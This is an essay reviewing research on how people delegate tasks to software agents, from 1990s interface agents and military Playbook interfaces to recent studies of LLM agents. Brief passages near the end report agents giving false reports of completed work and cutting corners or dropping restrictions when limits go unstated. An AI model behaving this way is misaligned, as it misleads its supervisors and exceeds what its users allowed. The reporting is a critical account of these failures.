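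Kasbah could rely on such a short list because selling a used CD involves few decisions. For the Lisbon trip, a user could enter a maximum extra fare and a latest arrival time, but might not think to say what the agent should do if the hotel had no room on the last night.

The Internet Softbot, built at the University of Washington, took on more varied jobs. Its users filled in a form, which the program translated into a logical statement of the goal, such as fetching all of a researcher's reports that were not already stored locally. Etzioni and Weld recognised that people find it hard to specify orders perfectly, so they were designing a dialogue in which the Softbot would keep working while it asked questions. Their model was an assistant who asks whether a delivery really has to arrive by eight, since nine would cost much less. The 1995 version could do little of this, and it rarely ran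 for more than a few days without a restart.

### The debate of 1997

Shneiderman and Maes debated twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent interfaces and in March at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. According to a press release from CHI 97 (1997), advocates of direct manipulation argued that it had been solving difficult problems for two decades and still had plenty of room to improve. They also argued that most people wanted control and a sense of accomplishment, which autonomous agents would not give them.

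Shneiderman's main example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long each had waited for a decision on treatment. His team noticed unexpected lines in the chart and first took them for a bug, but they turned out to be groups of people charged with drug possession in one county on a single day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. His deeper objection was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused.

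Shneiderman also listed products that had failed. They included Q&A, Intellect and Lotus HAL, which let people query databases or run spreadsheets in ordinary English, and the Postal Buddy, one of several machines with a humanlike manner. He did concede "half a point", which was that adaptive methods could be useful beneath the interface, provided that what the user saw stayed predictable. A car engine, for example, adjusts itself while the driver just presses the pedal.

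Maes replied that people don't want to do some jobs, however good the interface is. She wouldn't repair her car's engine, for example, even with a perfect interface for it. She said agents would complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, since users would always need a good way to do the task themselves. An agent could highlight parts of Shneiderman's film-finding chart that its user might like. She agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. She considered "the true challenge" to be designing the interface between user and agent so that people could understand what the agent did and never felt out of control. Shneiderman said he might have written her slide on this point himself.

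Maes observed that she and Shneiderman were partly talking about different problems. His users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were casual users of a disorderly and changing Web. An audience member complained that Shneiderman's charts were irrelevant, since everyone wanted good visualisations, and asked him for examples of agents doing harm. He offered one in a note to the published debate. A colleague of Maes's had photographed the CHI session with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had called a kind of agent, and nearly all the pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took some of the blame for failing to explain how the camera worked.

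Shneiderman had the better evidence in 1997, because the products on his list had failed. His scepticism about ordinary language now looks less justified, since people direct most agents by typing sentences. Maes was right that people would want to delegate, but programs took about thirty years to become capable of much of the work she had in mind. Neither of them had a tested set of interface conventions for giving users the understanding and control they both wanted.

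### What designers already knew

In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, first published in 1994, Norman expected the main difficulties to be social. Users would need to be able to find out what an agent had done for them and to trace and undo its steps. The agent should take no expensive action without explicit permission, and private matters should stay private. Norman added, "We don't yet know how to do this." He expected people to want full reports at first and later find them annoying, but still want the option, just as they like being able to check a bank statement that rarely contains an error. He was also dissatisfied with every existing way of instructing an agent. Bookings and payments depend on events outside the agent's control, and even professional programmers find that kind of coordination hard.

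Erickson, in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, began with an incident at Apple, where he worked. An energy-saving system switched off the lights one Saturday evening, and a six-year-old girl asked her father who had done it. He told her it was the computer. She asked him to make the computer do it again, but he couldn't. Erickson thought users of any program that acts on its own would similarly want to understand what had happened, control the program and predict what it would do next.

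He also explained why the undo command, which had helped make cut and paste safe, would not be enough. Undo works when users start every action themselves and notice mistakes soon afterwards. When a program has acted unasked, they may notice a mistake late and not know what to reverse. They may also describe the event differently from the program. For example, somebody looking for a way to control the fourth-floor lights may not recognise an entry about a power subsystem.

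Users might also give up on a partly intelligent program too early. Erickson describes DowQuest, a news service that accepted questions in plain English. Its first list of articles usually included some irrelevant ones, and some people concluded the system was no good and never used it again. They missed its most useful feature, which let them pick a few good articles and ask for more like them. Erickson thought their reaction was reasonable, since people are right to reject a spreadsheet that adds incorrectly.

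Users can move, open and close any object on a screen in the same few ways, even if they have never seen it before. Erickson came close to asking for conventions for agents when he suggested that users should have equally consistent ways to find out what an agent will notice, what it will do, what it knows and where it is. A platform owner could have put these into a toolkit, as Apple had done with menus, but no standard set appeared.

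Milewski and Lewis (1997), in *Delegating to Software Agents*, questioned whether people would use even well-designed agents. They noted that people often avoid delegating, and they pointed interface designers to management research, where delegation was already an established subject. This usefully corrected Negroponte, who had said it was obvious that people wanted to delegate more.

Much of this advice still applies. But an interaction design pattern must include a solution as well as a problem, and these writers mostly described problems. Maes's thresholds were a specific solution, but they had not yet been shown to work well for users or spread to other companies' products.

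### The Office Assistant

Microsoft put humanlike helpers in front of far more people than any laboratory did. In 1995 it released Bob, an interface for home computers with cartoon guides. Etzioni and Weld predicted that May that Bob would die out for the same reason buyers had rejected talking cars, and two years later Shneiderman listed it among the failures. Office 97 nevertheless included the Office Assistant, an animated character, best known as the paperclip Clippy, that offered help while people worked.

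The Assistant came out of Lumière, a Microsoft research project that used a person's actions and words to estimate how likely they were to need help. In an early study, Eric Horvitz and colleagues had human experts play the part of the program, watching people use a spreadsheet and sending them advice. The team reported in 1998 that users took even mistaken advice seriously and started trying features they had no use for. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and sent more advice of the same kind.

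Lumière's help window had a "volume control" that let users set how probable their need for help had to be before any appeared, much like Maes's tell-me threshold. *Making Agents Less Annoying* finds this ironic given the Assistant's poor manners, noting that a person whose help is declined doesn't somersault for half a minute before leaving. Horvitz, who later worked out a general rule for when a program should act or ask, has said that the Office team used fairly simple rules to decide when the character appeared. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001, with advertisements that made fun of Clippy, and dropped it from Office 2007.

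Clippy is weak evidence against delegation, because it mostly gave advice and left the work to the user. But it shows how a design can lose its most useful control when it moves from the laboratory to a product. It probably also made companies warier of anything that looked like an agent, though this effect is hard to separate from the earlier disappointment with Bob and the English-language products.

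### Weak agents or a deliberate choice

Some of the best evidence that the agents were too weak comes from people who built them. Maes wrote in 1995 that the agents on sale "barely justify the name", since they typically just followed rules a user had specified. That year she also guessed, in an interview in Elon University's collection of predictions, that her own mail agent would become a product within about two years. Elsewhere in the collection, she doubted that anybody would ever build agents with common sense and an understanding of why people do things.

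The difficulty lasted well beyond the 1990s. Bicking (2014), a programmer, tried to explain why others in his field avoided building even simple agents. His first answer was that agents would be "chronically buggy". An agent might buy plane tickets when its user wanted concert tickets, or get lost because an airline had changed its site. Users who gave it rules would also become programmers and have to find and fix their own mistakes.

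There is less evidence that the field rejected agents. In 1995 Negroponte called them the most fashionable topic in interface research. Apple, the company that had done most to spread direct manipulation, helped fund Maes and Kozierok's work. Apple, Hewlett-Packard and Digital had all made videos around 1990 that showed agents as the interface of the future. The parts that worked did reach products, which suggests that companies chose direct manipulation largely because agents kept failing. If preference had been the main obstacle, we would expect to find good agents that companies declined to sell.

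The choice still had an effect, because it left few researchers working on the interface for delegation. Many interface researchers worked on direct manipulation, while most agent researchers worked on making agents cleverer or more lifelike. Shneiderman complained in 1997 that Maes and the other organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents among its topics. Shneiderman was not neutral, but Erickson, who thought agents worth pursuing, described the same gap and found remarkably little research on how people reacted to agents.

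### What survived

The most successful idea from this period was collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar tastes have liked. MIT News described two early examples from Maes's group, HOMR for music and Webhound for web pages. By 1997, the company Maes helped found had changed its name from Agents, Inc. to Firefly, and Shneiderman could not find the word "agents" on its website. He found buttons and lists to click on, and the filtering was hidden. Online shops and streaming services now recommend things in much the same way.

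Other designs also left the last step to the user. Nardi and colleagues at Apple built software that recognised phone numbers and addresses in ordinary documents and offered actions for the user to choose from, much as phones do today. Rhodes (2000) described agents that display possibly useful information in a way that is easy to ignore. These designs helped establish conventions for suggestions, but software that only makes suggestions doesn't need limits on its authority or a way to reverse what it has done.

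A few conventions for real delegation did become established, all for narrow tasks. Mail programs filter spam without asking the user and keep the removed messages in a junk folder where the user can find them. On eBay, a buyer can enter a maximum price and let the site raise the bid in steps, a limit much like the $9 floor in Kasbah. In both cases, the designers could foresee what might go wrong and keep the damage small.

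Maes had deliberately worked on tasks of this kind. When an audience member asked in 1997 how the two positions applied to cockpits and medical systems, she replied that she had concentrated on applications where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. Shneiderman answered that researchers had long studied cases where errors can do serious harm, including cockpits and the control rooms of nuclear reactors, under the name of supervisory control. The term means directing and overseeing automated equipment instead of operating it. He said he would love to see the people in the room pay more attention to the subject.

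## Delegation interfaces in aviation and robotics

Supervisory control was already an established subject when Shneiderman recommended it. One of its founding works, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), is about remotely controlled underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, the arms were clumsy, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) explains that Sheridan and Verplank proposed a compromise in which a person assigns tasks to a machine and then monitors it.

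A system that T. L. Brooks was building at MIT around that time shows how this could work. The operator assembled a short program by pressing labelled buttons, for example to grip a nut, turn it and pull until it came off its bolt, and could save it as "NUT-OFF" to run later on another nut, even one facing a different way. Pulling on the control stick immediately returned control to the operator. By 1980, Chu, Crooks and Freedy were describing a "task-oriented supervisory command language" to the US Office of Naval Research in *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation*. People were therefore designing languages for delegation three years before Shneiderman's article on direct manipulation.

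### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. For the choice of a new flight to Lisbon, their levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The user finds and books the flight |
| 2 | Lists all the flights |
| 3 | Lists a few of them |
| 4 | Suggests one |
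| 5 | Suggests one and books it if the user approves |
| 6 | Books one unless the user objects within a set time |
| 7 | Books one and always tells the user afterwards |
| 8 | Books one and tells the user only if asked |
| 9 | Books one and decides for itself whether to tell the user |
| 10 | Books one and ignores the user |

The scale became very influential among robot designers, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. Other writers have since proposed levels of autonomy for AI agents. But Johnson and colleagues point out that the original heading limited the scale to a "single elemental decisive step". Moving a trip takes many such steps. A user might want level 7 for comparing hotels and level 5 for paying, so no single number describes how much autonomy the user wants the agent to have.

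Even for one step, a higher level doesn't always give the computer more power. If an agent lists three flights and the user has no other way to see what is available, the agent has made much of the decision by leaving the others out. Johnson and colleagues also distinguish autonomy as the ability to work without help from autonomy as freedom from outside control. A machine may be capable of doing an entire job unaided and still act only on a person's orders. Its level doesn't show which kind of autonomy it has.

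*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns a separate level of automation to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this model, an agent could collect and compare fares by itself, suggest a flight and leave the payment to the user. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American missile-defence system that is highly automated in the first three stages but lets a person control whether the action goes ahead.

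Some evidence suggests that the stages need different treatment. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One kind of software listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others ranked the pairings or recommended the best. Correct recommendations improved decisions more than the plain list did, but accuracy fell sharply when the recommendations were wrong, which didn't happen with the list. Accuracy fell more with software that was right 80% of the time than with software right 60% of the time, probably because people relied more on the 80% version.

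Separate levels for each stage are an improvement, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe how operators behave in complex real systems, where the predictions often don't match what people observe. The models also cover how much a designer should automate but not how an operator should give instructions. Playbook was an attempt to give operators a way to instruct automation.

### Calling a play

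The human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the Playbook interface with several colleagues, taking the idea from team sports. An American football captain calls a play, a task template that the whole team has learned by name, and the players fit it to the situation on the field without the captain directing their every step. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes a prototype that let one person plan a mission for several uncrewed combat aircraft.

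The prototype depends on a task model that the operator and the planning software share. The model divides each large task into a hierarchy of smaller ones, with rules about which are optional and which must come first. For example, an attack on an airfield consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include suppressing the air defences. Flying in must begin with take-off. Many tasks also have blanks to fill in, such as a location.

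The operator first chooses a play, say "Airfield Denial", from a list on the screen. The play needs a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the operator can mark on a map. The operator can also make choices further down the hierarchy, such as whether the aircraft should fly in formation. When the operator presses "Finish Plan", the planning software fills in the remaining steps and displays the result. If it can't find a workable plan, perhaps because the target is too far away for the fuel available, it reports the problem, and the operator can withdraw some choices and try again. Once there is an acceptable plan, a separate program carries it out and makes small adjustments as conditions change.

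A plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. Miller and colleagues deliberately left the rest open, because a complete plan would have to specify details that nobody can know in advance, such as moving the wing flaps to 3.17 degrees at a certain hundredth of a second. They note that the only practical examples of fully specified missions are records of missions already flown.

A "Move trip" play for the Lisbon journey might have one required blank, the new departure date, and separate tasks for the flights and the hotel. The planning software would check both before paying for either. It would find that the hotel had no room on the last night and report that it couldn't move the whole stay. The user could then choose between a shorter stay and another hotel before the software paid for anything, which the one-sentence request to an agent didn't guarantee.

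The prototype had only three top-level plays, and operators couldn't yet add their own. Miller and colleagues had used it to plan missions on the ground but had not tested whether it helped people.

### Five types of delegation

A play is only one way to hand over work. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* (2005) describes five types of instruction and the duty each gives the person or machine receiving it. The examples here apply them to the Lisbon trip.

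| Type | Example | The subordinate's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get me to Lisbon a week later than planned." | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible |
| Plan | "Change the flights, then change the hotel." | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible |
| Negative constraint | "Don't book a flight with a stopover." | Avoid it, or report that this is impossible |
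| Stipulation | "Keep me in the same hotel." | Include it, or report that this is impossible |
| Policy | "Saving money matters more than staying all four nights." | Get the best result by this measure |

The difference between a goal and a plan is easy to overlook in ordinary language. Someone given a goal may change the method if it isn't working, while someone given a plan should keep to it. "Move my Lisbon trip one week later" could be either. If changing the ticket costs more than buying a new one, an agent that reads the sentence as a goal might buy the new ticket, while one that reads it as a plan would pay the change fee.

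Policies are useful for events that nobody thought to mention. Miller and colleagues built a separate prototype in which military commanders gave numerical values to requests for space on a communications network. A request for weather information might usually be worth 0.2, but 0.8 if it came from a reconnaissance task and asked for data from a particular satellite. Commanders put the more specific rules first, and the first rule that matched a request set its value.

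Senior commanders could have policies too. Suppose a junior commander values a request at 0.9 and the next commander up values it at 0.5. If the senior policy takes priority, the value becomes 0.5. If a third commander values it at 0.7 and the rule at that level is to take the average, the value becomes 0.6. The network software could then weigh the request against others without consulting the commanders. Few people would want to assign such numbers when planning a holiday, but a user could express the same kind of preference by saying that money matters more than the fourth night.

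No prototype handled all five types. The aircraft version of Playbook handled plans and stipulations, the network system handled policies, and Miller thought adding the rest would be fairly simple. He acknowledged that the work was still a proof of concept and that delegating to a badly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves.

### Tests of plays

The first substantial tests used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two equal teams of robots. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had participants supervise up to eight robots with a simple form of Playbook. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, send robots to individual points on the map (waypoint control), or do both.

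In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, and the delegation interface helped participants win more often and finish sooner. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported slightly more effort. The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how general the commands were and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

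That last result is awkward for Playbook, because commanding large teams was one of the main reasons for developing it. Several ways to give an order may help only when the operator has time to choose among them. The experiments do support keeping manual control alongside plays, which is close to Maes's view that agents should complement direct manipulation.

A play could also leave people badly prepared for a situation it doesn't fit. They might expect it to work anyway, or lose practice at doing the job by hand. Research on this question funded by the US Army had produced three experiments by 2011. In one test, operators of three simulated drones faced an event that none of the plays suited. They responded fastest when they had the most general plays and could also take manual control. This is encouraging, but a single surprise in a simulator can't show how months of relying on plays would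 affect someone's skills.

Researchers have since tried Playbook in other settings. In 2021, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa reported an evaluation of it for airliners with one pilot instead of two. The pilot calls and modifies plays with an automated teammate. Twenty pilots tried the Playbook interface and preferred it for working with the teammate. In interviews, they stressed the importance of human-like communication. Their preference is evidence that pilots would accept such an interface, but it doesn't show that they flew better with it.

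### Design patterns for pilots and naval crews

*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) describes design patterns for a fighter pilot who commands several uncrewed aircraft. In earlier work from the same institute, the uncrewed aircraft divided up a complex task among themselves, and pilots had trouble following and controlling what the aircraft did. The newer pattern puts a single planning program between the pilot and the aircraft. The pilot can give a task to the whole team, choose which aircraft does it, fix its place in that aircraft's queue, or set an exact time for it.

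Eight German Air Force pilots tried this in a simulator and compared it with scheduling every task by hand. The planner saved an average of 0.9 seconds per task after the researchers excluded times over 20 seconds. Most of the excluded times came from manual scheduling, so the average probably understates the benefit. The saving was clearer when a new task affected others in the schedule. The pilots made only five errors, too few for a firm comparison. They made three when scheduling by hand and took about 180 seconds on average to find and fix them. They made the other two with the planner, which flagged the conflicts, and needed about 20 seconds.

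In complex situations that needed several aircraft, the pilots gave the task to the whole team 81% of the time. The planner turned these orders into 105 tasks for individual aircraft, and the pilots reassigned only nine, all of which the planner had given to the pilot's own jet. For simpler tasks, the pilots usually chose which aircraft would do the task and where it would go in that aircraft's queue.

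*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to uncrewed surveillance boats for the Dutch defence ministry. It adapts an eight-level NASA scale and gives the levels names that people can use in conversation. Under "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and the operator chooses one. Under "play delegation", it selects a ready-made play within the operator's limits and allows time for a veto. Under "goal delegation", it can create new tasks and start them before the operator intervenes. Under "mission delegation", the operator sets the mission and has no further contact.

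Two naval experts tried one interface for delegating tasks and another for delegating goals as a simulated situation became more urgent. Neither interface was clearly better throughout, so van Tuijn and colleagues combined them. In the combined version, the software gathers and interprets information largely by itself and explains its interpretation. It then proposes a ranked list of actions, and the operator can overrule its proposals. Routine manoeuvres go ahead automatically, but actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict need approval. This is similar to setting a separate level of automation for each of the four stages.

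They also wrote a smaller pattern for carrying out an action, in much the same format as Alexander's. The crew decides before the mission which kinds of action need approval and can lock that choice for the most critical ones. However, an action labelled "human-approved" goes ahead if the operator approves it or if a visible countdown runs out. This is worrying because an operator who is busy with something else may "approve" an action by failing to notice it.

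Two more experts evaluated the mixed pattern, bringing the total to four. Van Tuijn and colleagues label the smaller pattern a concept and say the benefits they claim for the mixed one still need testing. Neither is an established pattern yet by the standard of several independent products and tests with users.

### Why little of this reached consumer software

The task model is the most obvious obstacle. Somebody has to decide which tasks exist, how they divide into smaller ones and what each requires. This is practical for a squadron that flies a limited range of missions. But a general assistant might have to move a trip, dispute a phone bill and find a plumber on the same day, and nobody could have written a play for everything its users might want. Airlines and hotels would also have had to let the assistant inspect and change their bookings.

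Something like a play did reach consumers in home automation, where the range of tasks is small. Home-automation systems offer named "scenes". Choosing "good night", for example, can lock the doors, turn off the lights and lower the heating. A scene usually follows a fixed list and doesn't need a planner, but people have little trouble with the idea of a named bundle of actions. This suggests that the work of building task models limited the use of plays more than any dislike of them did.

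Playbook is also designed for trained users. Miller and colleagues wanted its tasks to be ones "any well-trained operator should know", and Heilemann's and Tokadlı's pilots already knew how to fly. Someone who moves a trip once a year won't memorise its subtasks. But the need for training is partly a result of having no conventions. Ordinary computer users learned cut and paste, and people might also have learned a "Move trip" play if every travel site had offered the same one.

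The last possible reason is that the people who knew about delegation belonged to a different research community. Military and aerospace organisations did much of the work. For example, *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) had contributors from NASA, the US Air Force, the Israeli defence ministry, universities and a private company. It was about how several operators could share several drones, which was remote from most people's computer use.

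But the separation was not complete. In 1999, Miller and two colleagues presented their "tasking interfaces" at the International Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, where Shneiderman and Maes had debated two years earlier. Tokadlı and colleagues published their pilot study in a journal of human-computer interaction. An interface designer interested in plays could have found this work. The separation probably slowed the exchange of ideas, but consumer companies would still have had to build the task models, and most of what they could have borrowed was a prototype with little testing.

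### Language models and the task model

Language models remove much of the first obstacle. An agent can break "Move my Lisbon trip one week later" into steps even though nobody has written a play for it. It can also use much of the everyday knowledge that earlier planners lacked. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) calls this knowledge the "backplane", meaning the unstated rules and priorities behind an instruction. For example, a traveller shouldn't have to tell an assistant that if the hotel in Lisbon is full, a room in Porto won't do.

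But besides helping the software understand requests, Playbook's task model limited what a play's name could mean, so the operator knew roughly what to expect. It also gave the planning software definite rules for checking whether a plan was possible. When a language model makes up the steps for each request, the user has no fixed list to learn, and the model may not check the hotel before it pays the airline. Developers can enforce that check with ordinary code, but that means writing part of a task model.

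Miller also assumed that machines would not deliberately mislead a supervisor about whether they were following instructions; he wrote that they had never done so yet. That assumption now looks optimistic, because misreported work was a common complaint in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected. Many of the false reports may have been mistakes, but they still misinform the supervisor. Plays require the machine to report what it can't do, which is of little use if its reports are unreliable.

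Pilots who direct AI in ordinary language may no longer need to learn the names of plays, but they still have to learn what to include in an instruction. *Implementation of Human–AI teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* treats writing prompts, the typed instructions for a language model, as a core skill for airline pilots who fly alone. It cites research in which that skill improved task success in single-pilot scenarios by 64%.

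## Telling an agent what to do

An agent told to "Move my Lisbon trip one week later" has to make decisions the instruction doesn't cover, even though most people would say they understood it. The agent has to decide how much extra to pay, whether to give up the user's aisle seat for a cheaper fare, and what to do if the hotel is full. The user may have meetings in Lisbon that also need to move, or meetings at home in the new week that can't. Somebody may be expecting the user on the old dates, and the instruction doesn't specify whether the agent should write to them.

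Underspecification is the usual name for this gap between what an instruction says and what somebody must decide to carry it out. An agent can close part of the gap by checking the old booking for the seat and a calendar for the meetings. But only the user knows whether a fourth night in Lisbon is worth another €80. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, so omissions aren't random. Better agents won't remove this problem, because an agent that could carry out every reasonable reading of a request equally well still wouldn't know which one the user meant.

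Leaving a limit out of an instruction may do more harm than leaving out the goal. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, unclear goals made agents less likely to complete the task. Unclear limits made them less likely to stay within those limits, and they seldom asked what the limits were. *LHAW* (2026), which removed details from long tasks, describes agents that cut corners or dropped restrictions. An agent can't book a flight without knowing where the user is going, but without a price limit it can easily book one that costs too much.

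### How people brief each other

Armies have long faced this problem, because the officer who gives an order is often out of reach when something unexpected happens. In manuals such as *Mission Command* (2019), the US Army tells commanders to state their intent as well as the task. A statement of commander's intent gives the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation that should exist at the end. Subordinates can then adapt without new orders if the original plan fails. Orders also include constraints, which are things the subordinate must or must not do.

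A Lisbon request that states a purpose, a task and limits might read: "My client has moved our meeting to Thursday the 19th. Move my flights and hotel a week later. I'll pay up to €150 extra, and please don't write to the client." The first sentence is probably the most useful, because it lets the agent work out that losing the last night of the stay matters little, but landing on Thursday evening would make the trip pointless. Miller's five types of instruction cover the task and the limits, but none is specifically for stating the purpose.

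The Army checks that subordinates have understood an order. Soon after receiving it, they tell the commander what they understand the intent and their own tasks to be. Once they have made a plan, they explain how they mean to carry it out. Misunderstandings are still common. In a test that Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer, reported in *Military Review* in 2000, company commanders received an order from their battalion commander and then had to respond to unexpected events. Their decisions matched the battalion commander's intent only about a third of the time, although they all had similar training.

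A standard format can't guarantee understanding, but it makes omissions easier to notice. A lieutenant who receives an order without a purpose knows something is missing, whereas a text box accepts the short Lisbon sentence without indicating that anything was left out.

*AM-Bench* similarly advises people who use agents to state the limits first, such as which data the agent may open and which changes need approval, and then describe what a finished job looks like. A request to "look into this fault" could mean diagnosing it, proposing a repair or completing the repair. The advice is sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether following it helps.

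### Methods in use

Designers have tried several ways of getting more of the brief out of the user's head.

| Method | What the user provides | What the agent returns | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A request in the user's own words | The finished work | The user leaves out something important |
| Form or template | Answers to fixed questions | Work based on those answers | The form has no place for what matters this time |
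| Standing instruction file | Lasting rules and preferences, written once | Work that should follow them every time | The agent overlooks a rule, or the rule is out of date |
| Questions before work starts | Answers to questions the agent has chosen | A fuller statement of the task | The agent asks too much, or about the wrong things |
| Plan preview | Approval or changes | A list of intended steps, then the work | The user approves it unread, or the agent departs from it |

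Forms are the oldest remedy, and Kasbah's sellers used one to set their lowest price. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) recommend templates for common tasks, so that leaving something out becomes a deliberate choice. They also suggest letting people pick from lists, since recognising an option is easier than remembering it. A "Move trip" form could have fields for the extra fare and the hotel, but its designer might not foresee that a client mustn't hear about the change.

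Programmers commonly give agents standing instructions in a text file, which the agent reads at the start of each job. The file typically explains how to test the code and what style to follow. Claude Code uses a file named CLAUDE.md. In August 2025 OpenAI released AGENTS.md, a format for use with many companies' agents, and more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it by that December. AGENTS.md is a convention for the file's name and location, but it requires no particular headings, so programmers still have to work out what to include.

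A traveller could keep a similar file with entries such as "aisle seat" and "ask me before spending more than €200". But the model reads these rules as text and may not follow them, a common complaint in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected.

Some agents also keep reusable procedures, which *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls skills. A skill covers the order in which to use tools, the checks to make and how to recover from errors. A skill for moving trips could include checking the hotel before paying the airline. Skills resemble the plays in Playbook, except that the user doesn't need to know their names or steps.

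### Questions before work starts

An agent can also ask about what the user left out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague research requests into three groups: asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. Stating an assumption works well enough for a research report, because a reader who disagrees can ask for another report. When an agent is changing a flight, the user needs to see the assumption before the agent pays.

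Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to question a simulated user about programming tasks before starting work. The model favoured relevant questions that the user could probably answer. It did as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Beyond a certain point, further questions took up the user's time without improving results, and results sometimes got worse. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods which ask about equally often can differ substantially in how well they recognise when a question is needed.

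Real users seem willing to answer. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build or analyse spreadsheets with an agent in Microsoft Excel. Each person did one task with a version that started work at once and another with a version that asked questions and then proposed a plan. The planning version never repeated a skipped question. If it needed the answer, it made an assumption and included it in the plan.

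Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions. With the planning version, they stated 44% of their requirements in answer to a question and only 14% after the agent had changed the spreadsheet. With the other version, they stated more than 41% after the agent had made changes. Many people apparently know what they want once somebody asks, but don't think to mention it beforehand. A late requirement is easy to accommodate in a spreadsheet, but an airline may charge for a second change.

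### Plan previews

In a plan preview, an agent shows the user how it will do the work, much as a subordinate would tell a commander. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks about anything it finds unclear, then shows its plan as a series of ordinary sentences. The user can edit the sentences, type a request for changes or accept the plan. A plan written as a computer program would be more flexible but harder for users to read.

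Previews can also help users correct an agent's plan when their request was clear. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, they can change that step.

When 12 people tried Magentic-UI on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets, they often edited the plan to add their own preferences. Several found the plans wordy, and three were disappointed that the agent didn't adopt their changes. Even the basic layout can confuse people who haven't seen one before. In an early test of *Plover* (2026), another system built around plans, one of six participants saw a panel showing a proposed new plan and thought it listed additions to the current one.

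People tend to like previews, but there is weaker evidence that previews improve the work. In the spreadsheet study, participants preferred the planning version on almost every measure, yet the finished spreadsheets had much the same features. They also spent longer with it, averaging 10.4 minutes against 8.8. Of the 24 participants, 14 spoke well of being able to edit the plan, but only ten changed the first plan in any way and only two edited the plan directly. Kumar and colleagues work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to Excel.

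In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) found something similar with 16 scientific researchers working on their own projects. Cocoa puts the plan inside the researcher's document. The researcher can assign each step to the agent or do it themselves, run the steps one at a time, and revise the remaining steps after seeing a result. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. For how easily they could steer the agent, they gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 and gave a chat window connected to the same agent a 3. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly.

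Mozannar and colleagues found a much larger effect in a test without people. They had a language model play a knowledgeable user on 162 questions that required research, and the share answered correctly rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question and could also help during the work. In 18% of tasks, it supplied the final answer. The test suggests that a well-informed helper is valuable, but it does not show how much of the gain came from reviewing the plan.

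Users can also make a plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of these studies, gave 248 people six everyday tasks, including booking flights between London and Amsterdam. About half could edit the agent's plans. The flight plan was already perfect, and its average quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.6 and 4.8 on a five-point scale when people could edit it. Editing improved the plan for a currency exchange, where the agent had combined two transactions into one step, but only from 2.0 to about 2.4. The plan for booking a television repair was flawed, but at least 90% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

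That agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, so its plans are weak evidence of how well current models plan. The participants' behaviour may have changed less than the models have. People relied more on the more accurate battlefield software, and they may likewise read better plans less carefully.

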